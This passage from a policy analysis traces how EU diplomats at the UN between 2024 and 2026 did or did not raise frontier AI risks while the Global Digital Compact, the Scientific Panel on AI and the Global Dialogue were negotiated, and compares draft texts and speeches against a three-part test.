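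This loss of content probably made the phrase easier to accept. But two months later, several sponsors from the Global South, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, endorsed the Seoul ministers' much blunter text. No one had publicly asked them to accept such wording at the UN.

### The Chinese resolution

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American text "more general" and described his own country's resolution as a text about capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The UN General Assembly's record shows that the Chinese resolution also passed without a vote, on 1 July 2024. No European government insisted on one. ABC News reported that the resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support.

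Resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), asks developed countries to help others with training, infrastructure, research centres and technology transfer on agreed terms. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This was obviously pointed at the time, as Fu criticised an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI on the day the resolution was adopted.

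The Chinese resolution, which followed the American one within four months, also excludes military uses. It reduces the American list of risks to a statement that misused AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", with a similar half-sentence about open models. It keeps the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and most of its definition, but leaves out privacy and adds the principle of "artificial intelligence for good for all". It also has no provisions on testing, whereas the American resolution had some.

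The resolution fails all three parts of the test, but this is weak evidence about anyone's attitude to frontier risk, because a text on skills and computing power has no particular need to discuss models that escape control. The Compact is better evidence because it was meant to lay foundations for governing AI internationally.

### What the Compact's drafts lost

Two ambassadors, Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, ran the negotiations. Sweden is an EU member, but Eneström's job was to find wording that all states could accept. In February 2024 the two ambassadors left the AI chapter as a placeholder while other UN talks continued, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-generated report of the session. When they presented a full draft on 5 April, Milambo said its AI proposals drew on the American resolution, the work of the Secretary-General's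 advisory body on AI and the comments they had received, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024).

The 1 April draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) was much bolder about institutions than the resolution. The draft is worth comparing with the 26 June revision and the text that governments adopted.

| | First draft, April | Second revision, June | Adopted text, September |
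| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown" | Risks to sustainable development and to people's wellbeing and rights | As in June |
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, early warning "as necessary", common assessment methods | Annual reports on impacts and risks | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, with no timetable |
| Policy dialogue | Yearly, with experts from AI safety institutes among others | Yearly, bringing together member states | Governments and all relevant stakeholders |
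| Link to the AI summits | Promote safety standards developed through them | None | None |

Two of von der Leyen's four pillars from Bletchley, shared safety standards and international alerts, had thus appeared in some form in a UN draft. The early warnings would have come from scientists instead of "trusted flaggers", and the draft contained no procedure for acting on them. It also named no frontier model or specific severe hazard, so it would have failed most of the test. But a panel that reported twice a year and could raise an alarm would have been a natural place for evidence about loss of control.

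By June all of this was gone. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* shows that the panel's work on common methods and definitions was still in the first revision, which also had the panel contribute to "mitigation measures", but was dropped from the second. The first revision, released on 15 May according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*, had changed the chapter's aim from governing emerging technologies to enhancing their international governance, which is more modest. The United Nations draft of June still called for compatible "safety standards" and "robust human oversight", without specifying what either involved. It also called for companies to carry out human-rights impact assessments. These are a kind of duty, but they apply to digital technology in general and don't involve testing for dangerous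 capabilities.

The public record doesn't show which governments asked for the cuts. Developing countries are not the obvious source, because the Group of 77 had called the AI proposals "a good basis" in April. Many delegations at the same meeting complained about duplicating existing bodies, and a government could object to a panel with early-warning duties on those grounds however dangerous it thought AI was.

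Governments adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September as part of a larger agreement, the Pact for the Future, according to the technology industry association CCIA (2024). The Pact itself covers military AI in its chapter on peace and security.

### What the EU asked for

EU diplomats pressed hardest on human rights. At a session on the subject in May 2023, they argued that people's rights should have the same protection online as offline (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2023), and they repeated this in nearly every later statement. They also asked for a UN service to advise governments and companies on human rights and technology. The April draft asked the Secretary-General to propose one. The June revision only took note of existing efforts by the UN human rights office, to be funded from "existing resources".

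The EU protested within a week. In the European Union's *EU Statement* (2024) of 1 July, its ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, regretted the "weakening of the human rights references" and asked for stronger wording on the advisory service. He got part of what he wanted. The adopted Compact mentions the service but gives it no new budget. The wider language on rights became firmer over the negotiations. The April draft had aimed at an "inclusive, open, safe, and secure digital space", and the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, added that this space should respect, protect and promote human rights.

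The EU did better on stakeholder participation, the principle that companies, engineers, academics and civil society should help governments to govern digital technology. Lambrinidis said that the EU could not support "centralized multilateral structures" that pushed these groups aside, and he defended the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN meeting open to all of them. The Internet Society (2024), which campaigns for an open internet, found "strong references" to this model in the July draft. The AI dialogue also became more open. In June it was to bring together member states and only receive input from others, but the final text gives all relevant stakeholders a part in it. Many other governments wanted this too, so the EU cannot take sole credit.

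The EU also got most of what it wanted on funding. The April draft had proposed a global AI fund of 100 million dollars, and the June draft kept the fund but dropped the amount. Lambrinidis objected that the fund would divert scarce money from existing programmes. The adopted text asks the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing and leaves any fund for later.

None of the EU's published requests concerned severe risks from advanced models. The closest was a request for human control over lethal autonomous weapons, which the European Union (2023) made in its written contribution to the Compact in March of that year. That is a military matter, which the Pact addressed in its security chapter. The contribution also contains the words "systemic risks", but they refer to very large online platforms, which have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

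In March 2023, the EU's diplomats still described the draft AI Act as the Commission had proposed it in 2021. That proposal had no tier for models with systemic risk, so the diplomats could hardly promote such rules at the time.

That excuse no longer applied by 11 December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on that tier and less than six weeks after the Bletchley summit. The *EU Statement* (2023) of that day warned about discrimination, disinformation and the replacement of human labour. It also observed that science and technology can have "unexpected or dangerous side-effects", but did not connect this to AI models. Lack of speaking time doesn't explain the omission, because the EU shortened the speech in the room but published it in full.

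Two months later Lambrinidis set out seven priorities for the Compact in the European Union's *EU Statement* (2024) of 12 February. The fifth was AI. He listed privacy violations, discrimination and threats to information integrity and democracy as harms, but did not link any of them to the most advanced models. According to Digital Watch, Costa Rica came closer to the systemic-risk concern at the consultations on 29 February. It wanted the Compact to separate safe AI from unsafe AI and pointed out that no multilateral framework guided the development of the most advanced technologies.

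The July statement is the most revealing because the EU was responding to a draft that had just lost its most useful provisions on AI risk. Lambrinidis did not object to their removal. He welcomed the revised language on new bodies and looked forward to discussing the scientific panel in more detail. He warned that technology without legal guardrails could lead to "a very dark future", but tied the warning to law and values in general.

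He was giving first impressions of a five-day-old text, so a single omission may not mean much. The EU's aims may also have conflicted. It wanted to keep UN structures light and decentralised, and a panel with a mandate to issue early warnings would have been a more powerful central body. If EU diplomats considered early warning at all, their preference for light structures would have counted against it.

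### The part of the AI Act that EU speakers promoted

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted at the time in *EU seeks global recognition of digital regulations* that the EU's 2023 contribution presented the AI Act and the EU's data protection rules as models for the world. In February 2024 Lambrinidis asked the Compact's drafters for a "risk-based, human rights-based approach" to AI and named the new Act as an example.

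That request succeeded. The AI chapter does not include the term "risk-based" in the April draft, but it does in the June revision and the adopted text. The term is the clearest trace of the AI Act's vocabulary in the UN documents of 2024, although other governments use it too.

The risk-based approach comes from the older part of the Act. The EU's 2023 contribution had explained it as sorting uses of AI by level of risk, with a few prohibited, some high-risk and subject to strict requirements, some subject to transparency rules, and the rest mostly left alone. The chapter on general-purpose models was added later and is separate from those levels. Delegates who had read the contribution would have thought of CV-sorting software and facial recognition when they heard "risk-based", and EU speakers gave them no reason to think of anything else. None of the joint statements of December, February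 and July mentioned general-purpose models. On 3 October 2024, two months after the Act entered into force, the EU again followed this classification when it told the Human Rights Council that "most AI systems pose limited to no risk" while certain systems do create risks (European Union, *HRC57*, 2024).

This pattern is consistent with how the delegation usually works. Rights-based language was long-agreed EU policy and needed no new discussion among 27 governments. The rules on general-purpose AI were only months old and had been among the most disputed parts of the Act. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding duties for such models in late 2023. But those three governments had also accepted the Bletchley declaration, so disagreement about how to regulate companies need not have prevented a sentence about the danger these models pose.

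Some requests may never have become public. On 12 July the facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), a blog post, reports that the EU, the Group of 77, the United States and several others had objected by 16 July, and criticises the talks for becoming much less transparent from then on. The EU could have asked for frontier-risk language at that stage, but any such request failed, because the adopted chapter contains none.

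The Compact left the composition and tasks of the scientific panel and the dialogue to further negotiations, which began in New York in January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The early-warning role that had been dropped in June 2024 could therefore be proposed again.

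## 2025: creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The idea of early warning soon returned in talks on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the two bodies promised in the Compact. Governments met in New York on 17 January 2025 to settle how the bodies would work. Ambassadors Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica ran the talks. Spain, like Sweden a year earlier, was an EU member in a neutral role. On 28 February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised what the two facilitators had heard so far. In their outline, the Panel would assess AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and impacts, look ahead to future developments, and offer "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies.

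Less than three weeks later the early warnings had disappeared from the text again.

### From early warnings to a yearly report

In the first draft resolution, dated 19 March and reproduced in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the facilitators kept the word "capabilities" and asked the Panel for "timely and adaptive outputs", but removed the horizon scanning and the warnings. The summary in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) shows that they had also removed "capabilities" by 15 May. In June they dropped the reference to timeliness and, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), specified that the Panel's report must be non-prescriptive.

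| Text | What the Panel assesses | Speed and warning | Later text on AI governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elements paper, 28 February | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts, risks | Horizon scanning, early warnings | Unspecified non-binding outputs |
| First draft, 19 March | Opportunities, risks, capabilities, impacts | Timely and adaptive outputs | Co-chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Opportunities, risks, impacts | Timely and responsive assessments | General Assembly declaration |
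| Revision 2, 4 June | Same as May | Yearly report, thematic briefs | Chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Same as May | Yearly report, thematic briefs | General Assembly resolution |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Same as May | Yearly report, thematic briefs | Negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Same as May | Yearly report, thematic briefs | Consultations on "common understandings" |

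The loss of the word "capabilities" matters because the AI Act ties systemic risk to what the most advanced models can do. A panel instructed to assess capabilities would have had to examine those models. But the word alone does not refer specifically to frontier risks, since it also covers abilities such as reading X-rays.

The drafts do not show who wanted the changes. In a letter published with the second revision, the facilitators attributed the new wording to edits from member states and to their own bridging proposals, without naming anyone (United Nations, 2025). Some of the cuts may have had nothing to do with attitudes to risk. The Compact provided only for assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, so the facilitators had gone beyond it when they added "capabilities". A delegation could have struck the word out simply to keep to agreed wording.

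The business group ICC also wanted a modest panel. It asked the facilitators to make clear that the Panel would do no new research and would collect existing knowledge, including from AI safety institutes. It also asked how the Panel would avoid contradicting the expert panel that advises the EU's AI Office. The adopted text restricts the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report work in the same way, so this isn't necessarily a weakness. But the Panel depends on what others have tested and published, which may be little for the newest models.

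Governments argued most openly over what should follow the first Dialogues. In their third revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the facilitators proposed that states negotiate a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. The proposal was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). On 17 July the facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The draft they circulated that day differs from the text adopted in August, so at least one government probably objected. The adopted version provides only for consultations in 2027 on "common understandings", which will inform a review of the Compact.

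Developing countries, meanwhile, secured more detailed text on capacity-building. In the United Nations draft of 4 June, the entry on this subject in the Dialogue's list of topics was just "capacity gaps". Three weeks later the entry covered access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and a separate paragraph contained a request for UN agencies to help. The entry on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI did not change in those weeks and gained no detail about testing or incidents.

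### What the two bodies may do

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends the Panel's 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Besides the yearly report, the Panel may write thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed, and its co-chairs may brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

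The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its stated aim is to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. The Assembly gave it seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and build AI;
- AI's effects on society, the economy, ethics, culture and language, and technical questions;
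- how compatible different approaches to governing AI are;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

The resolution fails all three parts of the test. The only models it mentions are open ones, which it presents as something to develop, and it names no severe hazard. It places duties on candidates for the Panel but none on AI developers. It takes the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the American resolution of 2024 but omits the provisions on testing and incident reporting that gave the phrase some practical content.

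The text also excludes military AI from its scope, and the exclusion became firmer with each draft. In early June the facilitators noted only that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. In the 24 June version, the resolution itself did "not touch" military uses, a clarification that Digital Watch singled out at the time. The adopted wording applies the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

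This exclusion doesn't explain the silence on frontier risk. The AI Act also excludes military uses but still covers loss of control and AI help for terrorists seeking weapons, so the Panel could study both risks without studying military AI. Cyberattacks are harder to separate from military uses, because criminals and armies can use the same model.

Nothing else in the mandate stops the Panel from studying severe risks either. The mandate refers to "risks" without a qualifier, and the members choose the subjects of their briefs. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, António Guterres expected the Panel to help governments "anticipate emerging challenges", which sounds a little like early warning. But governments could have asked the Panel to study loss of control, and they left its 40 scientists to decide whether the subject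 deserved attention.

### What the EU asked for

The EU spoke during the negotiations, but its main requests are visible only indirectly. On 19 February 2025, the Baltic States (2025) aligned themselves with a statement the EU had made at the same meeting, but did not repeat its contents. Their own priorities were human rights, a place for civil society and companies, and avoiding duplication of existing forums. They stressed the danger of AI being used to manipulate information and interfere in elections, which they called a "grave risk", but did not link it to advanced models.

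Denmark, Finland and Sweden made a joint statement that day with Iceland and Norway. The *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations* (2025) lists human rights first among six principles. The Nordic governments also wanted the Panel to promote "a common understanding of AI capabilities" and to produce extra assessments when necessary. They thought human oversight should continue throughout an AI system's life to reduce safety and security risks. The statement does not mention frontier models, but it is closer to the AI Act's concern than anything in the EU's published requests of 2024. The final text kept thematic briefs but left out the wording on capabilities.

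The same governments also insisted that the Dialogue should not lead to negotiated outcomes. Without negotiations, it could not produce a UN agreement on duties for AI companies, such as testing or incident reporting. The Nordic governments may have feared that a negotiated text would be worse than none, for instance because it might give governments more control over the internet, or they may have wanted rules on advanced AI to come from elsewhere. Whatever the reason, three EU members publicly opposed the kind of outcome that could have taken the substance of Article 55 to the UN.

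At other UN meetings that spring, EU diplomats adapted what they said about AI to each forum. At an informal Security Council meeting in April, the European Union spoke about AI and autonomy in weapons. In May, it told the Economic and Social Council, the UN's main body for development questions, how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. It also called for more scientific evidence, more investment in talent and computing power, and capacity-building.

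The EU gave its clearest account of its priorities after the talks, when the Assembly adopted the resolution. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, said it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to stakeholders first. The drafts only partly fit this account. The first draft required candidates for the Panel to disclose their interests. The second revision only encouraged them to, and the facilitators dropped a committee that would have helped choose the members. Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that campaigns for human rights online, called that version "a clear regression". Disclosure became compulsory again three weeks later, but the committee did not return, and in August governments restored a phrase about giving their own nominations due consideration.

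The independence that the EU wanted could still help address frontier risk, because scientists who do not answer to a government or company are freer to report that a model is dangerous. But diplomats who cared only about discrimination or surveillance would also have wanted independent scientists, so the request is weak evidence of which dangers the EU had in mind.

### The statement of 26 August

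The fullest public account of Denmark's speech is a UN press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A summary can leave out points the speaker made, so an omission here is weaker evidence that Denmark didn't raise a point than an omission from a full text would be. According to the summary, the Danish representative welcomed the consensus and said that it "sends a strong signal to the world" about the UN's relevance to technology and to technology's effects on societies and human rights. He also expected the new bodies to build knowledge among UN members, which would especially benefit developing countries.

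Nothing in the summary meets any part of the test. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, spoke about access, capacity-building and the full inclusion of developing countries. He said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. The two speeches differed mainly in emphasis. Southern states wanted a fair share of the technology and of decisions about it, while the EU wanted independent science and room for non-governmental participants. Neither side publicly regretted that the Panel had no early-warning role.

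The facilitators' own governments spoke in equally general terms. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, praised the consensus as a commitment to shared principles for responsible AI. Costa Rica had asked in 2024 for the Compact to distinguish safe AI from unsafe AI, but the resolution it helped write does not make that distinction.

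### The call for red lines

A month later, severe AI risk was raised in New York, mostly by people outside government. On 22 September 2025, at the meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced an appeal for an international agreement on what AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories warned of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, human rights abuses and the loss of human control over advanced systems, and asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026.

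That gave governments about fifteen months, which is very short for a treaty. But Armangau (2025), in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, reported that the signatories would be content if a General Assembly resolution were under way by the deadline and treaty negotiations could start. The appeal doesn't settle where the lines should be. Some of its examples, which include mass surveillance, the impersonation of human beings and AI that launches nuclear weapons, concern uses of AI more than the capabilities of frontier models.

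The campaign had strong European support. The French Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in Paris, was one of its three organisers. The signatories included Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Armangau also names two members of the European Parliament, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the Parliament's working group on AI, and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky. They signed as individuals, and their signatures bind neither the Parliament nor the EU's diplomats.

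Three days after Ressa's announcement, the President of the European Council and the minister who spoke for all 27 EU governments addressed UN meetings on AI. Neither mentioned the appeal. This does not prove that the EU rejected it, since governments seldom reply to open letters in speeches, but they could easily have supported its aim without accepting the deadline.

### The Security Council debate

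South Korea, which chaired the Security Council that month, held a debate on AI and international security that opened on 24 September and resumed the next day. Yoshua Bengio addressed it by video. (He and Ressa later became co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, according to a United Nations transcript.) The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that he said AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, yet scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people" and that will always follow instructions. He warned that humans could lose control of AI, that it could be used maliciously for biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and that it could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few hands.

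Most of the dangers Bengio listed match those the Code of Practice requires companies to assess. He asked for much more research into safe AI, with substantial government oversight. Security Council members therefore heard a clear explanation of the systemic-risk concern from a scientist who had worked on that code.

In the UN's summary, none of the European leaders who spoke that day took up his point about loss of control. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to govern AI as it had once governed nuclear weapons, but his warning was about hostile states and military AI. The presidents of Slovenia and Portugal talked about machines in war, and Poland's president talked about Russian cyberattacks. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, asked colleagues not to focus only on risks. The summary leaves out most of what each leader said, and the focus on war is not surprising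 because dealing with war is the Security Council's job.

The American delegate rejected the whole idea, saying that the United States opposed "centralized control" of AI by international bodies and listing "so-called 'existential risks'" among the fixations that endanger progress. If American diplomats had taken the same position over the summer, a paragraph on loss of control could have broken the consensus on resolution 79/325 even if no state in the Global South had objected.

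António Costa, the President of the European Council, spoke when the debate resumed on the Thursday, and Heise's *UN Security Council* gives the same day for his speech. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, he said that AI was already helping to undermine trust, spread disinformation and enable cyberattacks. He considered autonomous weapons the most dangerous development, because they could remove human accountability from decisions about life and death, and he named the risks as "miscalculation, escalation and proliferation."

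Miscalculation, escalation and proliferation are terms from arms control. Miscalculation usually means that one government misjudges another's intentions, perhaps because a machine has misclassified a radar signal. Escalation means that a clash grows faster than leaders can contain it, and proliferation means that more governments or armed groups obtain weapons. In each case the danger comes from how states and armed groups use AI. Even a simple targeting program could cause it, whereas systemic risk as the AI Act defines it requires advanced capabilities.

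The two concerns overlap. Cyber offence is on the Code of Practice's list, and a model that helped amateurs make a biological weapon would contribute to proliferation. But Costa did not make either connection, and he spoke of AI in general. He called for global standards, transparency and accountability, without mentioning tests or incident reports. His speech partly satisfies the hazard question, because it mentions cyberattacks, but does not satisfy the other two.

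He also presented the AI Act as the first comprehensive framework of its kind and asked for "the same ambition at international level". The Act was an awkward example because it doesn't apply to the weapons he had just called the greatest danger, though it does apply to the models Bengio had described the day before.

Guatemala made the most specific proposal on frontier risk in the resumed debate. Its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI that improves itself, copies itself without human help, or assists in making weapons of mass destruction. He went further than Costa both in naming severe hazards and in proposing limits on what developers may build. The proposal was not binding and came from a small developing country, but Martínez evidently saw no conflict between red lines and his call, in the same speech, for AI to promote sustainable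 development.

### The statement of 25 September

Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke on AI twice that Thursday. In the Security Council she represented Latvia and mentioned "vulnerabilities in cyber and biosecurity" among the challenges to peace. She did not mention such hazards when she spoke for the EU and its member states at the launch of the Global Dialogue.

The joint statement that Braže delivered for the European Union (2025) is the best evidence of the common position that autumn. She said that the importance of "a human-centric and human rights based approach" could not be overstated, and near the end she returned to a "human-centric vision" grounded in freedoms, democracy and the rule of law. She also called the UN "an appropriate forum" for dealing with the global effects of new technologies, so if the EU left frontier risk out of its statement, it was not because it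 considered AI outside the UN's remit.

She spent a good part of the speech on the Panel's membership. She said it should include AI experts "of course", but also people who understand the technology's social, legal, ethical, cultural and economic sides, so that they could explain the "opportunities, risks and impacts of AI on humanity". That phrase could cover catastrophic risks but doesn't mention them. The answer to all three questions is no, because the statement names no type of model, no severe hazard and no duty for developers.

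Braže said the EU was eager to share its experience of governing AI through the AI Act, along with support for research, innovation and capacity-building. But she did not mention that the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, had been in force since 2 August, 54 days earlier. Costa did not mention this either, and it is absent from the UN's summary of Denmark's speech in August. Ministers speaking for individual member states, rather than for the EU as a whole, may have mentioned it elsewhere that week.

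The EU had reasons for discretion, since the Commission could not yet enforce the duties and Heise noted that the Act was under heavy pressure, particularly from the United States. It could still have included a sentence of plain information. It also had a directly relevant example. On 14 September the Commission had closed its call for sixty independent experts to advise the AI Office on systemic risks and methods of evaluating models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on selection of experts for Scientific Panel* (2025). Eleven days later Braže described to the UN what a good scientific panel on AI should look like, but did not mention that Europe was setting up its own.

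## January to July 2026: the EU and the first Global Dialogue

On 12 February 2026, five months after Baiba Braže had described to the UN what a good scientific panel should look like, the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members, all experts recommended by Secretary-General António Guterres. The Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, but the American delegation insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments. 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

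Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that she also complained about how the UN had picked the members, and said Washington would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions.

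No EU state voted against the list or abstained, and the Associated Press reported that America's European allies voted in favour. But 72 of the 193 UN members did not vote, so the totals don't prove that all 27 EU governments voted. Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea. Its representative asked the Panel's new members to uphold its "scientific excellence and independence". In the UN's summary, she did not suggest what they should study, while China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

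The vote removed one possible reason for European caution, which was that mild wording might keep American support for the Panel and the Dialogue. By February American diplomats had rejected both, although the mandate named no severe hazard. EU diplomats may still have had other reasons to avoid the subject, such as American pressure on the AI Act.

### April: the EU's aims for the Dialogue

Governments next had to decide what the first Global Dialogue would discuss. Its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, another diplomat from an EU country in a neutral role. *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists the four themes they proposed: AI's opportunities and wider implications, the divides between countries, "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI,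 and human rights. Frontier risk clearly fit under the safety theme.

On 8 April the European Union told an informal meeting in New York that it wanted the Dialogue to cover how AI could serve the public interest, for instance by helping to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, close digital divides and protect human rights. The EU mentioned safety once, in a list of about a dozen subjects that also included multilingualism and gender equality, and gave information integrity as the only example. It asked the Dialogue to deal "specifically" with child safety and with the human-centric approach to technology. For this statement, the answer to all three questions of the test is no.

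The EU made many detailed requests but didn't ask for anything to be added under the safety theme. It wanted less time for plenary speeches and more for sessions with companies, researchers and civil society. It proposed a longer title for the human-rights theme. It objected to what it saw as duplicate sessions on making countries' rules compatible, a topic under the safety theme, because the duplication seemed to rank one theme above the others.

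Its most ambitious request was for "a clear follow-up mechanism", so that human-rights commitments made in Geneva would lead to "measurable accountability at national level". That is a lot to ask of a two-day meeting with no power to negotiate a text. The EU asked for nothing comparable on safety, such as a way to follow up serious incidents, and modest expectations of the Dialogue don't explain why, given how much it asked for on human rights.

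EU diplomats delivered almost the same text in Geneva, at a meeting that Switzerland organised with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. The European Union's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that they left out only the detailed comments on the programme, which they had already made in New York.

Both times, they promised a written submission by the end of the month. The UN's portal accepted such papers until 30 April, and the OECD (2026) later published its own. The EU's submission doesn't appear to be publicly available. This gap matters because a written paper has room for points that a short speech leaves out, and the submission may include frontier-risk language. The EU's next statement was much longer and more detailed than the April one, and may have drawn on the submission.

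### May: systemic risks, agents and independent checks

Daphné Barbotte of the EU Delegation in New York delivered that statement on 14 May, in English, Spanish and French. The full text, the European Union's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), addresses the four themes in turn. Much of it concerns the effects of AI on jobs, languages and the climate, the protection of women and children, surveillance, and who controls data and computing power. But several passages come close to the systemic-risk concern.

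Under the safety theme, Barbotte said that compatible rules would help prevent "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. She said this mattered especially for "systemic and universal risks", and that governments should build on "existing binding frameworks". She may have meant "systemic" in the AI Act's sense, which would fit her reference to binding frameworks. If so, this is a good argument for taking Article 55 to the UN, since a dangerous model from a country with lax rules could do harm everywhere.

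But "universal risks" is not a term from the AI Act, and Barbotte gave no example of either kind of risk. In the next sentence she named human rights and international law as the "common minimum base" for compatible rules. A delegate who didn't know the Act would have had no reason to think of biological weapons or models that resist correction. Under the test's rule, an unexplained mention of systemic risks doesn't count as naming a hazard.

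She was clearer about agentic AI. She wanted the Dialogue to give it "explicit attention" because it raises new problems of "accountability, oversight, and control" that existing frameworks don't handle well. This was candid, since the EU's own law is one of those frameworks. Her concern about "control" is close to the loss-of-control risk in the Code of Practice.

However, Barbotte raised the subject under capacity-building, and that affected the remedy she proposed. She wanted governments to prepare their institutions to govern agents, through skills and planning, but did not ask developers to show that they could stop an agent before releasing it. Public bodies need those skills, but the skills are of limited use if the company that built the agent can't control it.

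In her most substantial passage, Barbotte argued that trust "cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone" and that outsiders must be able to check AI systems throughout their life. She mentioned audits, traceability and validation, and cited cybersecurity and safety engineering as models. Her position goes further in one respect than Article 55, which leaves the initial evaluation of a model to the company itself. It also differs from the New Delhi declaration of three months earlier, in which all 27 member states recognised the importance of voluntary industry-led measures.

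Barbotte then said she wanted the Dialogue to produce agreement on shared methods for auditing, certifying and evaluating "high-risk AI systems". In the AI Act, that term refers to a separate category from general-purpose models with systemic risk. An EU diplomat is more likely than most to know the distinction, but Barbotte may have used the term in its everyday sense, which would include frontier models. Either way, the EU's only request to the UN that year for common evaluation methods used the Act's term for the other category.

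### June: the EU's questions to the Panel

On 19 June the Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, took questions from governments in the General Assembly. Barbotte, again speaking for the European Union, started from the principle that technology is not good or bad in itself and that everything depends on how people use it. This principle fits the AI Act's high-risk tier better than its systemic-risk tier. It fits loss of control especially badly, because a model might escape human control even if nobody misused it.

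Several of her questions still gave the co-chairs a chance to discuss systemic risks. She asked which AI risks the Panel considered "most acute and underappreciated" in international discussions. She also asked how the Panel could issue "interim advisories or rapid-response assessments" between its yearly reports, because AI was changing too fast for a yearly cycle. Governments had deleted early warning from UN drafts in 2024 and 2025, and no published EU statement had defended it. The EU was now asking the scientists whether they could provide something similar under the mandate that remained.

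Another question drew attention away from frontier risk. Barbotte remarked that many reports deal only with large language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. She asked whether the Panel would pay "equal attention" to robots, industrial AI and models that don't work with language. The request is reasonable given the Panel's broad mandate, and Europe hopes to compete in industrial AI. But the models in the AI Act's systemic-risk tier are mostly large language models or systems built around them, and equal attention would leave the Panel less time for those.

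The EU also suggested nine subjects for the Panel's thematic briefs:

- recent developments in AI
- the environment
- human rights due diligence
- education
- the labour market
- children
- cybersecurity
- malicious use by non-state actors
- AI's contribution to development and well-being

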